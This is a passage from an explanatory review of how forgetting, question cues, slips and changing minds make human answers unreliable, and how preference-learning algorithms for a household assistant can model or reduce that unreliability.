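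Cues in the conversation can work the same way, sometimes with large effects. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War survey in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% were willing, presumably because the earlier question made people think about fairness. Cues should matter most to people with considerations on both sides. In experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues that Zaller and Feldman cite, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important, but had no effect on others.

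The effect of a cue may also depend on age. *Measurement*, a chapter on how older people describe themselves, warns that normal ageing changes the influence of earlier questions. If Ruth's grandmother moved in and answered differently from everyone else, her opinions might differ, or the same conversation might have brought different things to her mind.

People should give steadier answers about things they often think about. Zaller and Feldman expected this for what they call doorstep issues, which are close to everyday life, and found some support for it in earlier surveys. The tenants hear each other's music every evening but may not think about the camera's pictures for months. Their answers about music should therefore be steadier than their answers about who may see the pictures, even if they care more about the pictures.

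Recalling something to answer a question is itself a use of that memory, which makes it easier to recall later. In the example of Ruth and the noisy guest, she had a 25% chance of thinking of the noise a week later. If the assistant had asked her about guests on the evening after the noise and she had mentioned it, that chance would be 59% under the first version of the equation. Her answers would become more consistent, but partly because an early question had made one reason easier to remember. If an assistant first asks someone on a bad day, that person may keep mentioning that day in later answers.

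Sam may also remember his answer rather than his reasons, and repeat it. Suppose he answers from a single consideration, so that two fresh answers would differ 42% of the time. If he repeats his earlier answer from memory half the time, the rate falls to 21%, almost the same as the 22% for someone who weighs seven considerations every time. But Sam's view would be no more settled than before, and once he had forgotten his earlier answer, the rate would return to 42%.

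People's memory for their earlier answers is far from perfect. If a third of Clayton and colleagues' respondents had remembered their choice and repeated it, the others must have given a different answer 37.5% of the time for the overall rate of changed answers to be a quarter. But hypothetical survey options are easy to confuse, and Sam is more likely to remember telling the assistant that his girlfriend can't stay on Tuesdays.

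Zaller and Feldman found unusually little instability for political questions in their survey, and attributed this to the gap of only a month and to people having discussed the issues in their own words. Either could have helped people remember their earlier answers. With a short gap, the same events are also still fresh both times, so a temporary influence can affect both answers and make them look more reliable than they are. If the assistant waits three months before asking Sam again, he will probably have forgotten his answer and what he was thinking about at the time, but he may also have changed his mind.

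## How can a learning algorithm allow for unreliable answers?

Once Sam has answered, the assistant has to work back from his answers to what he wants. For this it needs a choice model, a formula for how preferences produce answers. The standard one is the logistic model, which the kidney researchers used under the name Bradley-Terry. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the values Sam puts on two options, he chooses A with probability

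*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))])

If Sam says on 85% of occasions that he would like weeknight guests, the gap is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73.

But perhaps Sam always wants guests, and 30% of the time he isn't listening and guesses. Half of his guesses will be yes, so he will still say yes 85% of the time. The assistant would again calculate a gap of 1.73, although Sam's actual preference may be much stronger or weaker than that. The assistant's conclusion depends on its model of the respondent as well as on the answers.

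An easier question would distinguish the two versions of Sam, just as the obvious kidney pairs helped to rule out guessing. If the assistant asked about a guest who always cooks dinner, and this doubled the gap, the logistic Sam would say yes 97% of the time, while the guessing Sam would still say yes only 85% of the time.

The difference also matters when the assistant weighs one tenant's wishes against another's. If Joel says no to guests 95% of the time, his gap is 2.94 in the other direction, and an assistant that added up the gaps would side with him, even though he may only have listened more carefully than Sam.

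Researchers often test learning algorithms on simulated respondents, whose preferences they know exactly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built several for virtual robots that learn to walk or handle objects. Each respondent compares two clips of a robot's behaviour. One gives logistic answers, and another always recognises the better clip but reports the wrong one 10% of the time. The learning algorithms did fairly well with correct answers but often poorly with either of these respondents. On the hard task of getting a four-legged robot to walk, the algorithms did better when the respondent could call two clips equal, or skip a pair in which both were bad, than when it always picked the better clip.

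Simulated respondents are an imperfect substitute for people, though. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a pair of clips in which a scripted rater prefers the one where the robot ends up closer to its goal. A human rater prefers the other because the robot has flipped over in the clip the script chose. The human's choice is an error according to the script's reward function, but that function doesn't account for the robot flipping over.

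### What counts as an error

Sam's 85% would also fit someone who dislikes guests by 1.73 and tends to choose what he dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot distinguish values from errors, so asking more questions could not rule this out.

A system that made no assumptions could serve a person very badly. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Without assumptions, the system can't rule out any reward function, including that one.

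They call the missing assumptions normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody else has acted foolishly. The logistic model is itself a normative assumption, because it rules out the possibility that a person tends to choose what they dislike.

The assistant could also ask Sam which of his answers were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable too. In one experiment they cite, some people changed their minds about which answer to a decision problem was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers. The assistant would therefore also need a model of how reliably Sam identifies his own mistakes.

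To correct for a bias, a learning algorithm also needs to know how large its effect is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The algorithm would need to know the size of this effect for each product, and probably for each person.

### False beliefs and temptation

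Some researchers have nevertheless built specific errors into the choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered people who have false beliefs or who make plans and then abandon them. They represented the second problem with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of something *d* days away by

1 / (1 + *kd*)

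where *k* sets how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, they will take the $100 after all.

In the paper's main example, someone walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A walker who doesn't foresee the temptation sets out for the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, while one who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm tests many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely. It can also infer that a detour had nothing to do with temptation, for instance because the walker wanted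 noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed.

After seeing the same walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed routes like these to 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice, and these people also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This suggests that the algorithm's inferences in such cases are similar to people's. It can't show that the inferences are correct, because the walker was invented and had no real preferences to check them against.

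Similarly, because Ruth keeps switching off her alerts, a logistic model of her behaviour would imply that she doesn't want them, while a richer model could allow for her dislike of the chime. The best evidence for the richer model would be behaviour like the detour past the doughnut shop, such as Ruth asking for an alert that she can't switch off.

A model with more possible explanations also needs more evidence to choose between them. The 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it rose when Evans and colleagues made the model assume less noise in the choices. An assistant that expected temptation everywhere could attribute any choice it hadn't predicted to temptation, and would keep sounding the chime even if Ruth had stopped wanting alerts.

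### What people compare

A choice model also has to specify what people look at when they compare two options. When raters compare clips of behaviour, developers have usually assumed that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

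regret = *V*(start) − [sum of rewards + *V*(end)]

where *V* is the best total still achievable from a position. The formula then applies the logistic model to the difference in regret.

A hypothetical delivery van loses one point per step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly. But the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first.

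The usual model can fail here even with unlimited, perfectly reliable answers. If the van earned a point at every step instead of losing one, both clips' totals would rise by the same amount, and the model would predict the same choices from raters. The learning algorithm therefore can't distinguish a scoring rule that rewards the van for hurrying from one that rewards it for never arriving.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people they recruited online. They measured loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's actual answers.

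| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the losses into probabilities, but only approximately, because people could also say that two clips were equally good, and neither model can predict a tie with confidence. The regret model clearly fits better, but it leaves most of the variation in the answers unexplained. With large sets of comparisons, the reward functions learned under either model led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, those learned under the regret model did so more often.

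The researchers collected some of the data specifically to help the older model, so the comparison was not biased against it. But they also taught participants the rewards in dollars and excluded those who misunderstood the task, so the answers reflect a task that people had learned rather than their own values. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which will be less true when an AI system knows the task better than they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach of training people to answer as the model assumes.

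### Little work models forgetting

Few learning algorithms seem to model the respondent's memory, although memory explains much of why answers change. The closest example is one of the simulated respondents in *B-Pref*, which imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best. It multiplies the reward at each step by 0.9 for every step that follows, so the step ten before the last counts 35% as much as the last one.

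This kind of memory can reverse a choice. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two playlists. The first has nine songs she likes, worth 1 point each, then one she hates, worth −5. The second has nine songs she is indifferent to, worth 0, then one she likes, worth 1. The playlists total 4 and 1 if every song counts equally, but about 0.5 and 1 if Ruth remembers them as the simulated respondent does, so she would choose the second. An assistant that knew the value of the other songs but assumed perfect memory would conclude that she rates the hated song below −8.

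Lee and colleagues tested algorithms on this respondent without giving the algorithms a model of its memory. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that raters may give too much weight to the end of a clip and to its most intense moments. It tries to reduce the problem by showing two short videos side by side. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) gives more credit to the moments that a rater probably noticed, so it models attention rather than memory. *Preference Transformer* learns how much weight each moment in a clip carries. Its weights might pick up a bias towards the end, but it could not distinguish Ruth forgetting the beginning from Ruth disliking it.

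All this work is about what a rater retains from a clip, while recent papers on memory and preferences over longer periods tend to be about the AI system's memory. *HorizonBench* (2026) places conversations on a six-month calendar and tests whether a model never saw a preference, retrieved the wrong one or failed to update it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) predicts when annotators will prefer a response that draws on stored memories of the user. Such work could help an assistant that had lost track of Sam's answers, but neither paper models what Sam remembers when he gives them.

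A learning algorithm could include a model of the respondent's memory. In the example of the noisy guest, Ruth had a 73% chance of thinking of the noise the next evening and a 25% chance a week later. Suppose that if she is generally happy to have guests, she says no only when she thinks of the noise, and that if she is against guests, she says no 90% of the time. A no the next evening is then 0.90/0.73 = 1.2 times as likely if she is against guests as if she is happy to have them, so it is hardly any evidence. A week later, it is 0.90/0.25 = 3.6 times as likely. These figures are illustrative, and an assistant could reason this way only if it knew about the noise and how quickly Ruth forgets.

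### Belief and doubt about a norm

With norms, the assistant also has to distinguish having no evidence from having conflicting evidence. A 50% probability that loud music is allowed after ten could mean that the assistant has never asked or that the tenants disagree. Dempster-Shafer theory instead describes each claim with two numbers, as Olson and Forbus (2022) explain in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*. Belief is the share of the evidence that directly supports the claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The interval from belief to plausibility is [0, 1] when nothing is known, [1, 1] when the claim is certainly true and [0, 0] when it is certainly false.

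Suppose the assistant commits 0.6 to whatever a tenant tells it and leaves the other 0.4 open. When Marta says music is allowed after ten, the interval becomes [0.6, 1]. Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying their shares, discarding the products of contradictory shares and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Ruth agrees with Marta, so only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 stays open and the interval narrows to [0.84, 1]. Joel then says music is not allowed after ten, because it wasn't allowed in his previous flat, and the interval becomes [0.68, 0.81]. The interval narrows even though the tenants disagree, because its width measures only how much evidence is missing.

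The rule applies only to independent sources, and repeated answers from one person aren't independent. If Joel gave the same answer five months in a row and the assistant counted it as five pieces of evidence, the interval would fall to [0.05, 0.06], and his one mistaken memory would outweigh both Marta's and Ruth's answers. The assistant should therefore work out how much weight Joel's answers deserve together before combining them with anyone else's.

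The theory can also represent an answer that leaves several possibilities open. If Marta says that taking out the bins is allowed, the assistant can count her answer as evidence for "required or optional" as a pair, without guessing how much of it supports each. Olson and Forbus also record how common a behaviour is separately from whether people approve of it, so a system can learn that cheating is both common and forbidden.

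Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used such intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, two each of five types such as libraries and kitchens. In each place, Pepper chose at most three of six actions at random, such as talking quietly or walking around, and asked a yes-or-no question about whether each was allowed. They set the limit at three because more questions might annoy people.

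The first answer Pepper received about an action set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], as if one answer made the matter certain, and a conflicting answer then widened it. For example, the answer in the first library was that Pepper could not talk quietly, so the interval was [0, 0]. In the second library, the answer was that it could, and the interval became [0, 0.5]. Other entries in the published results are [0.5, 1], presumably because a yes came first. If so, the same two answers leave the robot with different beliefs depending on their order, which can't happen under Dempster's rule.

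The published intervals also imply that Pepper asked about six actions a second time in the same type of place, and that each second answer contradicted the first. These contradictions don't measure how unreliable people are, because one of the experimenters typed the answers, and Ayub and Wagner assumed they were correct. Each pair of answers also came from two different places of the same type, and two libraries, for example, can have different rules. The experiment showed that a robot can collect and store norms this way, but it didn't test what happens when the person answering forgets, guesses or changes their mind.

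*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms without asking. It placed them in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, such as which door to use or how to queue. For 200 steps, a model could move around and see a red cross appear on anyone who broke the rule. The best model then completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of test episodes. The models learned mostly from their own violations and made little use of other people's. A household's norms would probably be easier to learn, because the rules in the study were deliberately unlike familiar ones, but the result gives an assistant little reason to rely on watching when it can ask.

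### Errors, changes and discoveries

Algorithms that learn from the same person over a long time can treat a changed answer in different ways. Noise-robust training treats some answers as mistakes. In its simplest form, the learner assumes that a share ε of the answers are reversed, like the labels that Wu reversed, and calculates *P*, the probability of a yes without slips. If Sam says yes 85% of the time and ε is 10%, *P* is 94% and the gap is 2.71, compared with 1.73 if no answers are assumed to be mistakes. If ε is 15%, *P* is 100% and the gap is infinite. So a small error in ε can greatly change how strongly Sam seems to want guests.

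More elaborate methods followed *B-Pref*, including *RIME* (2024) and *TREND* (2025). Like *B-Pref*, *RIME* uses scripted raters, one of which reverses its answers at random. Robust training suits random errors because they don't depend on the question or the date. But if Sam's "no" answers were about a guest who stays for a week, the method would discard his most informative answers. In data from many annotators, it could likewise treat a minority's consistent opinion as noise. If Sam has changed his mind, his new answers will look like errors until they outnumber the old ones.

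Time-weighted training avoids this last problem by giving more weight to recent answers. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every time step between that comparison and the most recent data.

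The effect on Sam's ten answers about guests, eight yeses and two noes, depends on when he said no:

| γ | Weighted share of yes if the noes came last | If the noes came first | Weight of the latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no time weighting) | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 93% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 99.7% | 50% |

With γ at 0.5, the assistant would quickly follow a real change of mind, but half of its estimate would depend on the latest answer, which might be a slip. Time weighting can also amplify a passing influence. On the evening after the noisy guest, Ruth remembers the noise unusually easily, and the assistant would give extra weight to the answer she gave under that influence.

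Son and colleagues report that their method did better than ordinary training when preferences drifted and about as well when they didn't. But they simulated the drift, for example by switching the reward model that supplied the labels. In real data, apparent drift may instead come from a change in who is giving the answers. If a developer replaced its annotators in June, time weighting would favour the new annotators' opinions even if nobody had changed their mind.

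A later paper, *PEARL* (2026), deals with cases where only some people's preferences change, and aims to forget old data selectively. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users gradually reversed over three rounds and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a simpler method. The paper does not test preferences that keep changing, on the assumption that real ones settle after a while. That assumption would fail for a tenant who prefers quiet in winter and music in summer every year.

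Any such system will adapt late to a change, because it has to receive some answers first. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews lagged behind a simulated shift in a user's interests. A version that randomly varied which parts of the reviews it used recovered better than one that did not. Similarly, an assistant that stopped offering Sam the chance to have guests would be slow to detect that he wanted them again.

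Evidence from real behaviour suggests that allowing for change doesn't help with everyone. *MEMOIR* (2026) divided Amazon reviewers by how much their activity had changed. Its time-aware model ranked products better than a rival model for the quarter who had changed most and the quarter who had changed least, but worse for the half in between. But activity is a crude measure of preference, since parents who buy a cot one year and a tricycle the next haven't necessarily changed their tastes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that users kept returning to the same category in 77% of the histories it analysed, while their interest faded in only 13%. If household preferences are similar, an assistant that quickly forgot old answers would more often discard ones that still held than ones that were out of date.

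Another approach assumes that Sam is still finding out what he likes. Suppose his enjoyment of each visit follows a normal distribution with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and he says yes if his average enjoyment so far is above zero. His answers then become steadier even though his preference never changes, with the probability of a yes rising from 69% after one visit to 84% after four and 98% after sixteen.

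A learning algorithm based on this model would weight Sam's answers by his experience rather than by their date. An answer he gave last year after sixteen visits would count for more than one he gave last week in a flat where nobody had stayed yet. The algorithm would also take into account that if the assistant acts on an early no and turns guests away after one bad visit, Sam will never have the visits that would correct his answer. But if Sam's later answers were steadier only because he was tired of the question and had settled on a quick reply, the algorithm would wrongly give those answers the most weight.

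The assistant can also compare these explanations by how well each predicts the order of his answers. If Sam slips 20% of the time, any particular sequence of eight yeses and two noes has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.7%. If instead he changed from yes to no once, at a random point, and slips only 5% of the time, the probability of eight yeses followed by two noes is about 7%, or eleven times as high. If the noes were his third and seventh answers, the explanation with slips alone would be far more likely. But Sam could also have said no the last two times because he had just learned from bad visits that he doesn't like guests.

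## Which ways of asking give more dependable answers?

If the assistant can't tell from Sam's ten earlier answers whether he has changed his mind about guests, it can choose how to ask him again. Wording alone affects the answers people give. For example, people agree that many actions are prohibited when asked about them by name, but would not have listed those prohibitions unprompted. Researchers have also tried more ambitious methods, such as discussing people's reasons with them or teaching them a rule for answering.

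### Talking it through

Ruth may want the assistant to be respectful without having decided what that means in a flat with four people. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people work out such a definition while it learns from them. Users watched clips of a simulated agent picking apples on a grid of four orchards, only one of which belonged to the agent. The system grouped the clips, showed a typical one from each group, and asked whether the agent had been respectful and why.

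A language model then guessed what the user's verdicts depended on and suggested other things to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) gives an example from the same project, in which the system guesses that a user wants the agent to stay in its own orchard and asks whether it also matters if the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. Users could revise their verdicts after this discussion. The system then asked about a clip it found hard to classify. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to judge new clips on the user's behalf.

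In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo talked to the system and then labelled 50 clips themselves. The language model's judgments matched their labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the discussion. These figures give both kinds of label equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the figures were 65% and 53%. That gain is much less certain, with a confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

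These results don't show that people's answers became more reliable. Participants labelled the clips after the conversation, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, so the system may have scored well partly because it had helped create the definition used in the test. It may also just have had more text to work with, since Blair and colleagues report that it did better even with people whose opinions stayed fixed. The paper doesn't report labels from before the conversation, which would have shown how much the conversation changed people's views, or from a month later, which would have shown whether the new definition lasted.

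Conversation is also slow, taking 16 minutes on average in the orchard study and 18 in the car study. For the car, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels agreed with that person 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the conversation. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels took about seven minutes. In the orchard study, the same method agreed with participants only 59% of the time. Respect was probably harder to learn from examples because it could depend on the order of events, such as whether the agent cleared rubbish before it picked apples. The comparison may favour labelling, because participants had already thought about their views in conversation before they gave the labels. The system also ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer language model might infer more from the same conversation.

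In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what matters in divisive situations, such as when someone asks for advice about an abortion. Participants said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them, and 89% felt well represented. But feeling clearer is weak evidence that an answer will last. People who defended a swapped photograph were also confident, and in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people's reports of their attitudes became less reliable when they analysed their reasons. Researchers would have to interview the same people again to find out whether an interview helps.

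### Teaching people how to answer

Learning algorithms assume that raters compare clips by some rule, such as adding up the points in each. If raters follow a different rule, developers can change the algorithm, as Knox and colleagues did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes attempts to change the raters' answers instead. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gets 50 for arriving, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to get them to judge by the score so far or by regret, which is how far the driving fell short of the best possible.

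The researchers displayed each path's score or regret, taught people to calculate it and judge by it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by score, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | Target rule | People (method / control) | Answers that fit the rule: control | With the method |
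|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | Score | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% |
| Teach the rule | Score | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% |
| Teach the rule, then ask about a new game | Score | 10 / 10 | 60% | 86% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% | 73% |
| Change the question | Score | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, even though nobody told participants to use them. But it requires knowing the value of every outcome in advance, and an assistant that knew this about Ruth would not need to ask her. Teaching participants a rule also worked within the same game, though some of that effect may come from the question, which was worded to suit the rule each group had learned. In a new game about a spaceship, only the score rule carried over. The people who had learned to calculate regret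 found it harder to stay focused, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game had tired them.

Changing the question had a modest effect for the score and no clear effect for regret, which people already followed in most of their answers. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to how well each route was likely to turn out, but the answers moved significantly closer to the regret rule instead. Most of the groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated all of a person's answers as independent, so the reported p-values overstate how certain these effects are.

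A better fit with the rule could mean that people's answers became truer or only that they became easier to model. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned the score rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned the regret rule. Many people in the score group must therefore have given answers that fitted the rule without being convinced by it.

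When the algorithm assumed the score rule, it was also less likely to learn near-optimal driving from this group's answers than from the control group's, even though the control group followed the rule less closely. Knox and colleagues had pointed out that if both routes have the same number of steps, comparing their scores can't show whether each step adds or subtracts a point, and the researchers blame this problem for the result. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which only one route had reached the destination. In most of the other experiments, though, the algorithm learned better driving from the influenced answers.

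The researchers could check this because they had taught everyone the same points. Nobody has such a list for Ruth's values. If the assistant changes its question, it may get an accurate answer to a different question. Suppose all four tenants agree that a friend of Sam's may stay on a Tuesday, and she snores so loudly that nobody sleeps. Joel would say the night was awful if asked how it went, but he might still say it was right to let her stay, because nobody could have known. Both answers are true, but an assistant that took the first as his view on whether she should have stayed would start turning guests away. A precise question prevents this confusion, though it doesn't make Joel's opinion any more settled.

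Teaching people how a system learns could also tempt them to steer it. The paper cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes against their own judgement. If Sam wanted music to stop at one in the morning and knew that the assistant averaged everyone's preferred closing time, he could say three to pull the average later.

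### Choosing the next question

Sam will tolerate only a limited number of questions, so the assistant should pick useful ones. In active learning, a system asks whichever question should give it the most information on average. Suppose 1,000 sets of priorities would explain Sam's behaviour equally well. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining sets, ten yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the right one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

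The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a yes. It is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The information a system can expect from a question is

*H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*)

where the averages cover all the versions of Sam that it still considers possible.

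Suppose there are two such versions, one who objects to guests when Joel has an early shift and one who objects only to long visits. The assistant could ask about a single night before an early shift. If one version would say no 95% of the time and the other would say yes 95% of the time, the average *p* is 0.5 and the expected information is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If both versions would be equally likely to answer yes or no to some other question, the average *p* is also 0.5, but the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0. A simpler form of active learning asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, so it can't distinguish between the two questions.

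Unreliable answers slow the search. If Sam gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, each answer conveys at most 1 − *H*(0.14) = 0.42 bits, so finding one set of priorities among 1,000 would take about 24 questions rather than ten. As the assistant learns more, the questions that remain informative tend to be close calls for Sam, which people answer least consistently.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested both forms of active learning on simulated people who scored options by adding up weighted features. The system asked up to 50 questions, then predicted 1,000 further choices. The researchers compared its accuracy with the accuracy achieved by asking random questions.

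| Simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed priorities once, with five features | The information-based form often pulled ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed priorities after 20 or 30 questions, with ten features | Often no better, or worse, for the rest of the 50 questions |
| Considered features the system didn't know about | The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage |
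| Slipped at random after weighing the options | The information-based form stayed ahead, even with a lot of noise |
| Weighed the features differently each time | Almost no advantage |

Keswani and colleagues attribute the poor results after a change in preferences to the system's reliance on earlier answers. If the assistant has concluded that Sam only cares about Joel's shifts, it will ask about details of the shifts and stop asking about long visits. When long visits start to bother Sam, an assistant that asks at random would soon find out, while one that chooses questions based on Sam's earlier answers may not ask about them for weeks. The researchers suggest ignoring people's first answers, or giving them less weight, if those answers are likely to be unsettled, but a developer has to know this in advance.

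Random slips and shifting priorities both make answers inconsistent, but active learning coped well only with the slips. Its value for Sam therefore depends on whether he has a steady preference that he sometimes misreports or forms a new one each time he is asked. The simulations can't show which is closer to how people behave. The simulated people also had random weights, whereas a developer who already knew what most tenants care about could choose good questions before meeting any of them.

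Informative questions can also mislead the person answering them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack plates but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question offers a choice between carrying the plates low and stacking them, or carrying them high and not stacking them. A person who sees this will think the robot still hasn't learned to stack. Similarly, if the assistant asks Marta whether she would prefer a noisy guest who can't see the camera's pictures or a quiet one who can, she may conclude that the camera rule is open to discussion. In simulations and user studies, a robot that balanced informative questions with ones that showed what it had learned still learned as quickly as with existing methods. So the assistant could keep the camera rule fixed in both options and vary only the noise.

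### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Ruth may turn the music down at ten because she likes quiet or because she is doing it for Joel. To find out which, the assistant could wait for a night when Joel is away, or ask her, "Would you have turned it down last night if Joel had been out?" Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested such counterfactual questions in a simulation of the ultimatum game. One player demands a share of a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the demand. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

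In their model, a player's demand depends on the player's own values and on what the player takes the norm to be:

demand = *w* × (demand based on values) + (1 − *w*) × (demand based on the norm)

Suppose a player demands 600 out of 1,000, the opponent rejects it, and the player demands 600 again from the next opponent. The player may care only about their own values, which call for 600. Or the player may give equal weight to their values and the norm. In this model, a player who has seen only rejections takes the norm to be halfway between the lowest rejected demand and an equal split, which here is 550. The player's values would then call for 650, because 0.5 × 650 + 0.5 × 550 = 600.

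An observer can ask what the player would have demanded if the first opponent had accepted. A player who has seen only acceptances takes the norm to be 800, halfway between the highest accepted demand and the whole sum. Someone who ignores the norm would still say 600, while the other would say 0.5 × 650 + 0.5 × 800 = 725.

After watching ten rounds, the system in the simulation had a single explanation for only 57.4% of players. Asking an average of 1.8 counterfactual questions per player raised this to 83.5%. Playing further rounds with each player instead raised it to 86.7%, but took 8.2 interactions. Each counterfactual question settled about four times as many cases as each further round.

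Unlike the simulated players, who always knew what they would have done, Ruth has to remember the evening and imagine it differently, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn could be very demanding. She may also predict her own behaviour badly, as people did when they said what they would do about the mice. The assistant should therefore ask soon after the event, change only one circumstance, and compare her prediction with what she does the next time Joel is out.

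### How much does asking again help?

If a person's answers are 86% stable, like those to the hardest kidney pairs in Study Two, the majority of three independent answers matches the usual one with probability

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.947

or about 95%. The majority of five does so about 98% of the time. The assistant needn't always ask three times, because a third answer can't change the majority if the first two agree. By asking a third time only when they differ, it gets the same result with 2.24 questions on average.

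These figures apply to one person with a stability of 86%. Repetition helps less in a group that averages 86% but whose members differ. Suppose again that half of the group never changes its answer and the other half has a stability of 72%. Taking the majority of three answers raises the second half to 81% and leaves the first half at 100%, so the group's average rises only from 86% to about 90%.

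The bigger problem is that answers given close together may not be independent. Suppose Sam is in an unusual mood on 14% of evenings, and on those evenings he always gives his less usual answer. Asking him three times in one evening is then no more reliable than asking once, whereas the majority answer from three separate evenings will match his usual answer 95% of the time.

The same problem affects averages. Let each of Marta's answers about when the music should stop equal her settled view plus an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of her errors. The sum of *k* errors has a variance of *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

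σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

| Number of answers | Variance left if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 50% |

With ρ at 0.5, asking endless questions would reduce the variance only as much as getting two independent answers, which would halve it. If Marta's typical error is 20 minutes, averaging ten independent answers would reduce it to about 6 minutes, but averaging ten answers with this correlation would reduce it only to about 15 minutes. The formula covers only errors that vary around her settled view, not a constant error like Joel's.

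### What to repeat, and when

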